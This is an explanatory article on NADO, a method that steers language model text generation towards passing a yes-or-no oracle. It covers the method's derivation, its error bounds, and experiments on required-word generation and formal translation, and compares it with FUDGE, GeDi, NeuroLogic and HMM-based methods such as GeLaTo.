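# NADO: Controlling Text Generation with a Neurally-Decomposed Oracle

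## What problem was NADO built to solve?

NADO, short for NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle, is a method for making a language model produce text that passes a yes-or-no test, such as containing certain words or being formal in style. A small second network estimates, at each point in an unfinished text, how likely the finished text is to pass, and NADO uses these estimates to adjust the model's choice of the next word. Tao Meng, Sidi Lu, Nanyun Peng and Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles introduced the method in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022), with Meng and Lu contributing equally. They presented the paper as an oral at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Chang's page for the paper, 201 of 10,411 submissions received oral slots.

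### Choosing words before the text is finished

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the tokens so far, called the prefix, and gives every possible next token a probability. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, without ever revising earlier tokens.

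The base model is the pretrained model that someone wants to control. In the NADO experiments it was either GPT-2 Large, a general text generator from OpenAI, or MarianMT, a translation model. The requirement is defined by an oracle, a function that takes the input and a finished text and returns 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 if not. Suppose the input is the words "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and the text must use all of them, in any inflection. The oracle returns 1 for "The dog catches the frisbee that she throws" and 0 for "The dog catches the frisbee".

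The oracle can't give an answer for the prefix "The dog", because the finished sentence could still be acceptable or unacceptable. Useful guidance at that point would be the probability that the base model continues the prefix into an acceptable text. Computing this probability exactly means summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to generate, there are about 10^86 of them. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, treat this sum as the central difficulty of the field and sort methods by how they approximate it.

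Choosing each word without considering what comes later can lead to bad early choices. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the sentence must contain "snow". The model rates "summer" as a likelier next word than "winter", but "winter" makes it much easier to mention snow later. A harmless word can also lead to toxic text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word "her" is harmless but can lead to a violent continuation.

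Some requirements, such as poetic metre, are easier to enforce because a program can immediately detect and reject any word that breaks them. A program cannot check formality or topic this way.

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which means generating whole texts and discarding the failures. It needs no training and works well if one text in three passes, but it is impractical if only one in a million does. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, sampled 10 million passages from a medium-sized GPT-2 for a task of completing rhyming couplets and found essentially no correct couplets.

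The controlled model should also stay as close as possible to the base model, because an output can pass the test without being good text. The list "dog frisbee catch throw", for example, satisfies a keyword oracle but is not a sentence. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence. To compute the divergence of one distribution from a second, divide each outcome's probability in the first by its probability in the second, take the logarithm, and average over outcomes drawn from the first. If one model gives "all" and "the" a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). The order matters, since the divergence of the second from the first is 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

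### Retraining the model, or searching for the words

Meng and colleagues follow Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, in dividing existing methods into three groups: fine-tuning the model, retraining or redesigning it, and post-processing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and intervenes while it generates text. NADO is a post-processing method.

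Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired kind of text. Meng and colleagues object that it usually gives weaker control and becomes less practical as models grow. There was decent evidence that the control is weaker. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, report that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of recipes still added ingredients not on the list it was given. Ten times more fine-tuning data only modestly improved how well such constraints were met. They suggest this is because fine-tuning rewards general resemblance to the examples, and a model can come to resemble them in style without getting any better at meeting the constraint.

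Prompting, or simply asking the model for what you want, works well on models that have been through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. But GPT-2 and MarianMT had no such training. By 2025 prompting had become a category of its own, and *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) lists it alongside training-time and decoding-time control.

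For required words there was already a strong post-processing option, which was to search. Ordinary beam search keeps several of the likeliest partial texts at each step instead of committing to one. NeuroLogic decoding adds logical rules about which words must or must not appear, for instance "food or foods, and table or tables, and not chair". At each step it

- discards candidates that have already broken a rule beyond repair, as well as those that rank too low on likelihood or on the number of rules met;
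- groups the remainder by which requirements they have met, so that candidates with the easy words do not crowd out the rest;
- fills the beam from each group in turn, with a bonus for candidates partway through a required phrase.

On CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model must write a plausible sentence containing a given set of everyday concepts, this raised a fine-tuned GPT-2's average coverage of the required words from 82.2% to 97.7%. The A\*esque version also extends each candidate by a few tokens and raises the candidate's score according to how likely a missing word is to appear in them, so "winter" can score higher than "summer".

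Meng and colleagues criticize these algorithms for leaving the model's underlying token distribution unchanged and for not extending to abstract attributes such as style. The second criticism seems to me more important, since no list of words defines formality. Coverage of required words was already near 98%, so most of the room for improvement on that task was in sentence quality.

### Steering with a second model

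A second model can handle attributes that no word list captures. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which pairs the base model with a very small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. Before each token, PPLM computes which changes to the base model's internal activations would make the attribute more likely and shifts them slightly in that direction, typically three to ten times. A KL term keeps the altered output near the original. The base model's weights stay fixed, but the extra computation makes generation slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports about 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on the largest GPT-2, against 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

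GeDi, their own method, took about 0.1 seconds. It uses a smaller language model that can write in two modes, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. GeDi compares the two modes' probabilities to find which next tokens indicate the wanted attribute, then shifts the base model's probabilities towards those tokens. The comparison also removes some of the smaller model's biases. For example, a model trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" in both its positive and negative modes, so that preference largely cancels out.

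DExperts similarly compares two separately fine-tuned models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. It multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a power that sets the strength of control. Liu and colleagues tested it on harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% with GPT-2 Large to about 13% with DExperts, though the text was somewhat less fluent.

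Meng and colleagues object that methods in this family need outside labelled data to train the second model, shift the base model's distribution without any theoretical guarantee, or both. The objection about guarantees is fair. GeDi raises its classification probability to a power greater than one and then filters out low-scoring tokens, and Krause and colleagues themselves call these steps heuristics. The need for labelled data is a weaker objection, at least for toxicity, because DExperts made a substantial difference with a training set of only about 650 toxic comments.

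### FUDGE, the closest relative

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, is the method that NADO most resembles. Yang and Klein start from Bayes' rule. If *a* is the wanted attribute, then

P(next token | prefix, *a*) ∝ P(*a* | prefix + next token) × P(next token | prefix).

The base model already supplies the last factor. A classifier estimates the factor before it, which is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the controlled distribution.

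In the earlier example, suppose the base model gives "summer" a probability of 0.6 and "winter" 0.4, and the classifier puts the chance of "snow" appearing later at 0.05 after "summer" and 0.5 after "winter". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "summer" and 0.20 for "winter". After rescaling so that they sum to 1, "winter" has a probability of about 0.87.

The "future" in FUDGE's name refers to the completed text, whose properties its classifier predicts from a prefix. PPLM instead steers the very next token toward the attribute. In one couplet, the second line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE could have produced "clear" immediately, but it produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

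Yang and Klein describe training FUDGE's classifier on complete texts, each with a single label that they copy onto every prefix. A formal sentence of 15 tokens becomes 15 training examples, all marked formal. Since many prefixes begin both formal and informal sentences, the classifier does best by outputting the share that turn out formal. Meng and colleagues write that FUDGE relies on an external token-level oracle. "Token-level" is a reasonable description of the classifier's output, which is a score at every step, but nobody had to label individual tokens to train it.

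Only one of the three FUDGE experiments used external training text. For couplets and topic control, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on 10 million passages sampled from the base model and labelled by simple rules, such as whether a passage scans or whether a given word appears later. This is already close to what NADO does. The third experiment, which made translations from Spanish more formal, used sentences about entertainment and music from GYAFC, a collection of writing labelled for formality.

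The third experiment is the one on which Meng and colleagues compare the two methods, and their objection is strong there. The classifier has learned how often sentences *in GYAFC* that begin with a given prefix are formal, but Bayes' rule requires how often *the translation model's own* continuations of that prefix are formal. Because the two probabilities being multiplied come from different populations, their product no longer gives the distribution that the formula is meant to produce. The FUDGE classifier also doesn't take the Spanish sentence as input, because Yang and Klein assume that formality is independent of the source's meaning. NADO's network takes both the source sentence and the prefix.

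FUDGE still worked well, completing 44% of couplets correctly under a strict automatic checker, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM or plain GPT-2. It needs access only to the base model's output probabilities, and users can combine several attributes by adding the logarithms of the classifiers' estimates, provided the attributes are roughly independent. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE does not guarantee that the output will have the desired attributes. The classifier is an approximation, and to save time the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

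### What NADO promised

NADO keeps the multiplication but trains the estimate differently. The base model generates samples, the oracle marks each finished sample 1 or 0, and the second network learns from those marks. An extra training term keeps the network's estimates consistent from one token to the next. Meng and colleagues claimed that this would allow control without additional labelled data or changes to the base model, for any requirement that a yes-or-no oracle can express.

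The second network is meant to train without human-labelled data, but the oracle may still need some. For required words, the oracle is a short program that needs no labels. For formality, it was a classifier trained on human-labelled text. Sampling and training also take computation. Weng and colleagues group NADO with other trained predictors that need a lot of data and training time, and that struggle when the wanted attribute is rare. If the base model almost never passes the oracle's test, the network has almost no successful examples to learn from.

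NADO's own training does not change the base model's weights. In the required-words experiments, however, Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on text from each task, then held it fixed.

The oracle can be anything from a keyword check to a neural classifier, and NADO does not need access to its internals. The method is only as good as the oracle, and the paper lists as a limitation that an oracle may rely on superficial shortcuts. A single verdict on the whole text is also a crude way to express a request with rules nested inside other rules. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for such requests, describes PPLM, FUDGE and NeuroLogic as handling only flat constraints, and leaves open whether such methods would extend to nested ones. A programmer could write an oracle that checks nested rules, but its one-bit output would not show which rule the text had broken.

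## How does NADO turn a verdict on a whole text into guidance for each token?

The link between the oracle's verdict and the next token is the success probability, R. At a given prefix, R is the chance that the base model, continuing from there, produces a text the oracle accepts. If p stands for the base model's probabilities and C for the oracle's verdict, then

R(prefix) = Σ p(y | prefix) · C(y),

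where the sum runs over all texts y that begin with the prefix. The input, such as a list of keywords, stays the same throughout, so the formulas here leave it out. Before the first token, R is simply the base model's overall pass rate, written R(start) below. For a finished text, R equals the verdict itself, 1 or 0.

### The target distribution and the token rule

Meng and colleagues build on posterior regularization, a framework that Kuzman Ganchev and colleagues set out in 2010. It starts from the set of all distributions that meet a requirement and picks the one closest to the model. Here the set contains every distribution that never produces a rejected text. The closest one, q*, drops the rejected texts and scales up the accepted ones so that they sum to one:

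q*(y) = p(y) · C(y) / R(start).

Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution, but NADO has to produce it one token at a time, which requires the next-token probabilities of q*.

These follow from adding up q* over all the texts that begin with a given prefix. The total is p(prefix) · R(prefix) / R(start), because R(prefix) is the share of the base model's continuations that the oracle accepts. The same formula holds for the prefix with one more token. Dividing the longer prefix's total by the shorter one's gives the rule:

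q*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token) / R(prefix).

A token that doubles the chance of success therefore becomes twice as likely. This is the Bayes' rule formula from FUDGE, with "the oracle accepts the text" as the attribute.

Applying the rule to each token and multiplying the results recovers q* for the whole text. The first token contributes a factor of R(first token) / R(start), the second a factor of R(first two tokens) / R(first token), and so on. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves C(y) / R(start).

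The new probabilities also have to sum to one at every step. They do, because R at a prefix is the average of R over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

R(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token).

Dividing both sides by R(prefix) shows that the new probabilities sum to 1. In *DiNADO*, a later revision of the method, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) call the equation the forward consistency condition and interpret it as a Bellman equation, which in reinforcement learning relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Meng and colleagues also prove that no other set of next-token probabilities produces q*.

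### A two-token example

Suppose there are only two tokens, "a" and "b", and every text is two tokens long. The oracle accepts texts that end in "b". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. Its second token is "b" 10% of the time after "a" and 50% of the time after "b".

R is then 0.1 after "a", 0.5 after "b", and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 at the start. The rule gives "a" a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.26 = 0.23 as the first token and "b" a probability of 0.77. The second token is then certain to be "b".

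A simpler approach is constrained decoding, a technique for keeping generated code valid. At each step, it sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest. In the example, "a" is a legal first token because "ab" would pass, so it keeps its 60%. The method then forces the second token to be "b".

| Text | Base model | Verdict | Target q* | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
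| aa | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.06 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0.20 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Both methods always produce outputs that pass the test. But the base model produces "bb" more than three times as often as "ab". The target q* keeps that ratio, while constrained decoding makes "ab" more common than "bb".

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same distortion in real code. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model gives the highest probability, 57.44%, to `matrix_rank`, a function this version no longer has. It gives 19.21% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Constrained decoding lets the model begin with "matrix", since some valid names start that way, and then blocks "rank", so the model produces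 `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time.

Accounting for the blocked name from the outset would lower the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. Li and colleagues achieve this by letting the program backtrack and delete "matrix" once it turns out to be a poor start. NADO's rule would lower this probability in advance, because R after "matrix" is close to zero.

### Requirements that need to hold only some of the time

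A user might want a model to write about sports with probability 0.8, to take an example from Meng and colleagues. If r is the wanted pass rate, the rule keeps its shape but a new quantity S replaces R:

q*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · S(prefix + token) / S(prefix),

where S = αR + β(1 − R), α = r / R(start) and β = (1 − r) / (1 − R(start)).

Accepted texts become α times as likely, and rejected texts β times as likely. In the two-token example with r = 0.8, α is 3.08 and β is 0.27. S is always 1 at the start, and after "a" it is 3.08 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.55. The controlled model therefore starts with "a" 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of the time, compared with 23% under the strict requirement and 60% without control. Setting r to 1 restores the original rule, the only version the 2022 experiments used.

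This formula makes the pass rate exactly r, so it would lower the pass rate of a base model that already exceeds r. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) instead requires a pass rate of *at least* r. Its formula is equivalent when the base model passes less often than r, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

### Which way the KL divergence runs

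KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so "closest to the base model" is ambiguous until the order is specified. Meng and colleagues write that q* minimizes KL(p‖q), which is an average over texts drawn from the base model. That can't be right for a strict requirement. In the example, the base model produces "aa" 54% of the time, but every permitted q gives it zero probability, so the calculation divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens for every permitted q whenever the base model can produce a text that fails the requirement, so minimizing KL(p‖q) can't single out one permitted distribution.

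The other direction, KL(q‖p), averages over texts drawn from q, which never include a rejected one. For accepted texts, p equals q* multiplied by R(start), so

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − ln R(start).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q*. In the example, the minimum of the whole expression is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already used this direction and arrived at the same target distribution. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues use it too, but their stated reason is training stability rather than infinities.

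The error in the stated objective doesn't affect the rule. When r is strictly between 0 and 1, both directions are finite and give the same soft-constraint formula, which becomes the strict rule as r approaches 1.

### Learning R from the base model's own samples

Nobody can compute R exactly for real texts, so NADO estimates it with its second network, the auxiliary model. This network trains on samples from the base model that the oracle has marked 1 or 0. It learns to predict each sample's mark from every prefix of that sample, from the empty prefix to the finished text.

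A single label is a poor estimate of R, but the labels for a prefix equal R on average. Out of 1,000 texts from the two-token model, about 600 begin with "a", and about 60 of those end in "b". The prefix "a" therefore gets about 60 labels of one and 540 of zero.

If R̂ is the network's estimate, the cross-entropy training loss is −ln R̂ for a label of 1 and −ln(1 − R̂) for a label of 0. The average loss over many samples is −R ln R̂ − (1 − R) ln(1 − R̂), which is lowest when R̂ equals R, here 0.1. FUDGE also copies labels onto prefixes, but its samples don't always come from the model it steers.

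The network's estimates could still be inconsistent from one token to the next. For example, it might correctly give 0.1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b", but give 0.4 at the start, where it should give their weighted average, 0.26. NADO adds a penalty for such mismatches. The penalty is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the estimate as its chance of heads and the other with the average, which is 0.043 here. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty, and Meng and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for translation and 1.0 for required words. The penalty couldn't train the network by itself, since an estimate of 0.5 everywhere would be consistent.

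### Getting useful samples

In the translation task, the eight samples for each sentence were usually identical, which gave the network little variety to learn from. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried sampling at a higher temperature T, which raises each text's probability to the power 1/T to even out the distribution. With T = 5/3, two translations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would come up 79% and 21% of the time. To compensate, they weight each sample's loss by p(y) to the power 1 − 1/T, where p(y) is the text's original probability, which leaves the expected loss unchanged apart from a constant factor.

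Rare success is a harder problem. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 97% of 32-sample sets will contain no successes. Lu, Zhao and colleagues argue that rare successes also make the training updates noisier.

The 2022 paper uses a partly trained network to steer the base model, so that more of the samples pass. It then corrects for the steering with importance sampling. The loss weights each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered model, so the network still learns the base model's R. For example, a text that the steered model is four times as likely to produce as the base model gets a weight of one quarter.

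An untrained network can't steer generation, so the required-words experiments began with a warm-up stage that trained the network to raise the likelihood of texts that satisfy the constraint.

In those experiments, Meng and colleagues also departed from the theory by using top-p sampling at 0.8, which at each step keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 80% probability. They drew 32 texts this way for each set of keywords and describe no weighting to correct for the excluded tokens. In the two-token example, another "a" has a 90% probability after "a", so "ab" would never appear, and the network would learn that R after "a" is 0 instead of 0.1. They don't report how much this mattered for real text.

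### Generating text

The rule needs an estimate of R for every possible next token. The network outputs all these estimates at once, because running it separately for each token would be far too slow. NADO then multiplies each estimate by the base model's probability for that token. The products may not sum to one because the estimates are imperfect, so NADO rescales them.

Each step therefore takes one run of the base model and one of the auxiliary model. Meng and colleagues say this takes at most twice as long as running the base model alone, since the auxiliary model is usually much smaller. The auxiliary model had four layers for the required-words task and a three-layer decoder for translation, where they report 12 layers for MarianMT's decoder. The time estimate doesn't include sampling and training.

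The oracle only has to return a verdict, so it can be a black box, as the NADO paper describes it. The paper also calls the base model a black box, but that model has to supply its full list of next-token probabilities at every step, so a service that returns only text wouldn't be enough. In the translation experiments, the auxiliary model also shared MarianMT's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, which requires access to the model's internals.

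### How errors in the estimate affect the text

Meng and colleagues prove two bounds on how far NADO's actual output distribution, q, can be from the target q*. Both assume that at every prefix the estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, so that R̂/R lies between 1/δ and δ. For a text of L tokens, they show that

KL(q*‖q) < (2L + 2) ln δ.

If the estimates also satisfy forward consistency exactly, the bound no longer depends on length:

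KL(q*‖q) < 2 ln δ.

With 20 tokens and δ = 1.1, which means errors of up to about 10%, the general bound is 4.0 and the bound for consistent estimates is 0.19.

The gap comes from the rescaling, which can change a text's probability by a factor of up to δ² at each step. These changes can build up over the text. Consistent estimates need no rescaling, so errors in the middle of the text cancel, as the ratios did in the derivation, and only the errors at the start and the end remain.

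In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) find the same contrast in a more general setting and show that errors can grow with length. Their example has three equally likely tokens, "a", "b" and "c", and a test that rejects any text containing "c". The estimates are exact except that they are slightly too high after an "a". If they are 10% too high, each step chooses "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias adds up, but slowly. After 20 tokens the divergence is only about 0.02, so the bound of 4.0 is very pessimistic here.

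Rohatgi and colleagues also point out that a network trained to predict outcomes isn't guaranteed to be consistent. NADO's penalty pushes the estimates towards consistency but doesn't enforce it, so the tighter bound doesn't strictly apply to a trained network. Their algorithm, VGB, sometimes deletes the last token and tries again. If it has the true verdicts on finished texts, it can get arbitrarily close to the target distribution even when the estimates for unfinished texts are off by a bounded factor. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

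Neither of NADO's bounds guarantees that the output will pass the test. The true R is zero for any prefix that can no longer lead to an accepted text. A neural network's estimate, R̂, is in practice always above zero, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues note, so R̂/R is infinite for such a prefix and the assumption behind both bounds fails. This affects every requirement that the base model can fail, because a finished text that fails is itself such a prefix.

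Small errors at these points can matter a lot. Suppose that in the two-token example the network gives 0.02 instead of 0 for texts that fail and 0.98 instead of 1 for texts that pass. After "a", the base model gives another "a" a probability of 0.9 and "b" a probability of 0.1. Multiplying these by the network's values gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "a" and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 for "b", so the steered model fails 16% of the time from there. After "b" it fails only 2% of the time. A user who needs every text to pass would still have to check the finished texts with the oracle, but would discard about one in 20 instead of about three in four.

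## How well does the original NADO work?

Meng and colleagues tested NADO on writing text that contains required words and on translating casual Spanish into formal English. With its best settings, NADO met the requirement more often than the uncontrolled model in both tasks, and its text was closer to what people had written.

### Required words

The first task used three datasets. The model had to include seven given words in Yelp reviews and four in news text, keeping the exact form and order of the words in both. For CommonGen, it had to use three to five given concepts, in any order and inflection.

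The base model, GPT-2 Large, was fine-tuned in two ways. One version was trained to write sentences from keywords. The other was trained on the dataset's sentences without being given the keywords, so it relied on NADO alone to include them.

Coverage is the average share of the required words that appear in the output. BLEU scores the overlap of word sequences between the output and human-written references from 0 to 100, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words. These are the CommonGen results on the development set, which researchers use for tuning:

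| Base model | Control | BLEU-4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with keywords | None | 23.5 | 87.0% |
| Trained with keywords | Warm-up only | 24.8 | 90.2% |
| Trained with keywords | NADO | 30.8 | 97.1% |
| Trained with keywords | Warm-up and NADO | 30.3 | 95.9% |
| Never saw keywords | None | 3.9 | 8.5% |
| Never saw keywords | Warm-up only | 20.9 | 79.7% |
| Never saw keywords | Warm-up and NADO | 26.2 | 96.1% |

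The warm-up-only rows show whether NADO's gains come simply from adding a second network. With the keyword-trained base model, the same network after warm-up alone added only 1.3 points of BLEU and 3.2 of coverage, so most of the gain came from learning the success probability. With the other base model, most of the gain came from warm-up. Meng and colleagues say this model needed the warm-up in practice, but their table includes no NADO run without it.

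Given "kid", "room" and "dance", the base model wrote about a boy and girl dancing in a room and left out "kid". NADO produced "A kid is dancing in the room", which matches one of the references word for word. Given "create", "pottery" and "wheel", it produced "create a pottery wheel in the garden". This output passes the keyword check, but in the human-written sentences people create pottery *on* a wheel.

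In a human evaluation on 993 sets of concepts, two crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 3. The average overall rating was 2.37 for the base model, 2.47 with NADO and 2.56 for the references, so NADO closed about half the gap. Ratings for sentence quality, plausibility and meaningful use of the concepts also rose with NADO, and all four increases were statistically significant.

A smaller GPT-2 benefited less. Its coverage rose from 76.8% to 85.5%, similar to the larger model's gain, but its BLEU-4 rose by only 1.0 point, compared with 7.3 for the larger model. Meng and colleagues conclude that NADO needs a base model of decent quality.

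They also trained NADO without the penalty for inconsistent estimates. Coverage didn't drop even when the network overfitted, but sentence quality was less stable over long training than with the penalty. This fits the theory, in which consistency keeps the output close to the target distribution but doesn't guarantee that it passes the test.

On the other two datasets, BLEU-4 rose by less, from 4.8 to 6.0 on Yelp and from 3.4 to 4.5 on News. Coverage rose from 91.2% to 96.7% on Yelp and from 74.0% to 91.9% on News, a bigger gain than on CommonGen. But the results also include a second uncontrolled GPT-2 Large, listed as a baseline, which scored 5.3 BLEU-4 on Yelp and 4.2 on News. Against that baseline, NADO's BLEU gain on News shrinks to 0.3. Two versions of nearly the same system shouldn't differ by this much unless details of fine-tuning and sampling matter a lot, and the paper has no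 error bars to show how much. Meng and colleagues explain that generating text took too much computation to repeat the runs.

InsNet, a model that starts from the required words and inserts others around them, had 100% coverage on all three datasets. Its BLEU-4 score on News was 5.0, slightly higher than NADO's. On CommonGen, where good sentences often need to reorder or inflect the required words, it scored 18.7, much lower than NADO.

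Another problem with the comparison with search methods on CommonGen is that NADO's scores are for the development set, while those for NeuroLogic and its A\*esque version are for the test set. This could matter, since the uncontrolled models' coverage was 87.0% on the development set but 82.2% on the test set. We therefore can't tell from NADO's 97.1% and A\*esque's 97.6% which has better coverage. NADO's lead in BLEU-4, 30.8 to 28.2, is larger, but those scores also come from different sets of concepts.

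### Formal translation

The second task used a corpus of transcribed Spanish conversations. The English translations in the corpus are casual too, so Meng and colleagues computed BLEU against a fluent, formal rewrite that none of the models saw in training. A classifier trained on GYAFC, the dataset FUDGE had used, scored formality from 0 to 1.

NADO trained on 80,000 translations, eight for each of 10,000 Spanish sentences. FUDGE had about 105,000 training examples.

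| Method | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, ordinary sampling | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, temperature 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, temperature 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

NADO beat FUDGE by about three BLEU points, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in formality. The three NADO versions scored too similarly to show whether a higher temperature helped.

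Meng and colleagues conjecture that NADO outperforms FUDGE because its network learns from the base model's own samples. They may be right, but other differences between the systems could also explain the result. NADO's network has three advantages that FUDGE's classifier lacks: it reads the Spanish sentence as well as the English prefix, its training sentences came from the same corpus as the test sentences, and it is trained with the consistency penalty.

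The paper doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the training data by training FUDGE's classifier on MarianMT's samples, with the oracle's labels, and changing nothing else. It also leaves FUDGE out of the required-words tests. The stated reason is that FUDGE needs examples of both failure and success, and the datasets contain only successes. But NADO gets both kinds from the base model, and FUDGE could have used the same samples.

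It's also unclear how much more formal the translations are. Meng and colleagues found that NADO tended to fix words like "uh" and "gonna", the kind of superficial feature they warn the oracle may reward. In one of their examples, NADO's translation differs from MarianMT's only by a capital letter in "where there's trouble". The formality scores can't rule out that the changes are superficial, because the oracle and the classifier that scored the results were both trained on GYAFC. BLEU is a more independent check, though removing a filler word also brings a translation closer to the formal references.

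### Computing the success probability on a simpler model

NADO learns the success probability from samples, while *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) computes it exactly for a simpler model. Nanyun Peng co-wrote both papers. The second paper's method, GeLaTo, trains a hidden Markov model (HMM) to imitate the base model. The base model still proposes the next token, and the HMM supplies the chance of success.

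An HMM generates text by moving between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Once the current state is known, the earlier text has no effect on what follows, so we can work backwards from the end of the text.

Suppose an HMM has a "winter" state that produces the word "snow" 30% of the time and a "summer" state that never does. Before each token, it stays in its current state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. With one token left, the chance of "snow" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the current state is winter and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if it is summer.

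Now suppose there are two tokens left and the current state is winter. If the HMM stays in winter, "snow" either appears as the next token, with probability 0.3, or has a 0.24 chance of appearing as the last one, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.468. If the HMM switches to summer, the chance is 0.06. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.468 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.39. Each additional token adds one more round of the same sums, whereas listing every continuation would multiply the work by the vocabulary size.

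With several required words, the program needs a separate figure for each combination of words still missing, or 32 combinations for five words. GeLaTo's HMM had 4,096 hidden states.

The result is exact for the HMM but only approximate for GPT-2, so GeLaTo's estimates can be wrong, just as NADO's can. But if choosing a token would make it impossible for the required words to appear, GeLaTo's estimate for that token is exactly zero, unlike NADO's, so the model never chooses it. GeLaTo included every required word in every CommonGen sentence.

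Two later methods build on this one. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which handles any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed set of states. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: one for no progress, one for having just read "gets", and one for having found the phrase. A program can also combine automata with "and", "or" and "not".

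The other method addresses HMMs' weak response to context. Changing "coach" to "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one" barely changes an ordinary HMM's predictions for the next word. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) introduces Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), which uses the base model's internal representation of the prefix to predict which hidden state the HMM should be in. The HMM then computes the chance of success as before. LTLA adds about 14% to generation time.

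All scores below are for GPT-2 Large on the CommonGen development set. Success rate is the share of outputs that contain *every* required word.

| Method | Base model trained with keywords | BLEU-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADO | Yes | 30.8 | 88.8% |
| GeLaTo | Yes | 34.0 | 100% |
| NADO | No | 26.2 | Not reported |
| GeLaTo | No | 30.3 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | No | 32.1 | 100% |
| LTLA | No | 32.0 | 100% |

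NADO's 88.8% success rate and 97.1% coverage are consistent, though they may seem to conflict. If 11.2% of sentences each miss one word out of about four, average coverage falls by 11.2 / 4 = 2.8 points, to 97.2%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list the 88.8% only as "constraint" satisfaction, but in the GeLaTo paper, Zhang, Dang and colleagues label it as success rate, say they reproduced it themselves, and give the 97.1% coverage beside it. NADO's other scores are also identical in the GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and LTLA papers, so the 88.8% is almost certainly one measurement that the later papers copied.

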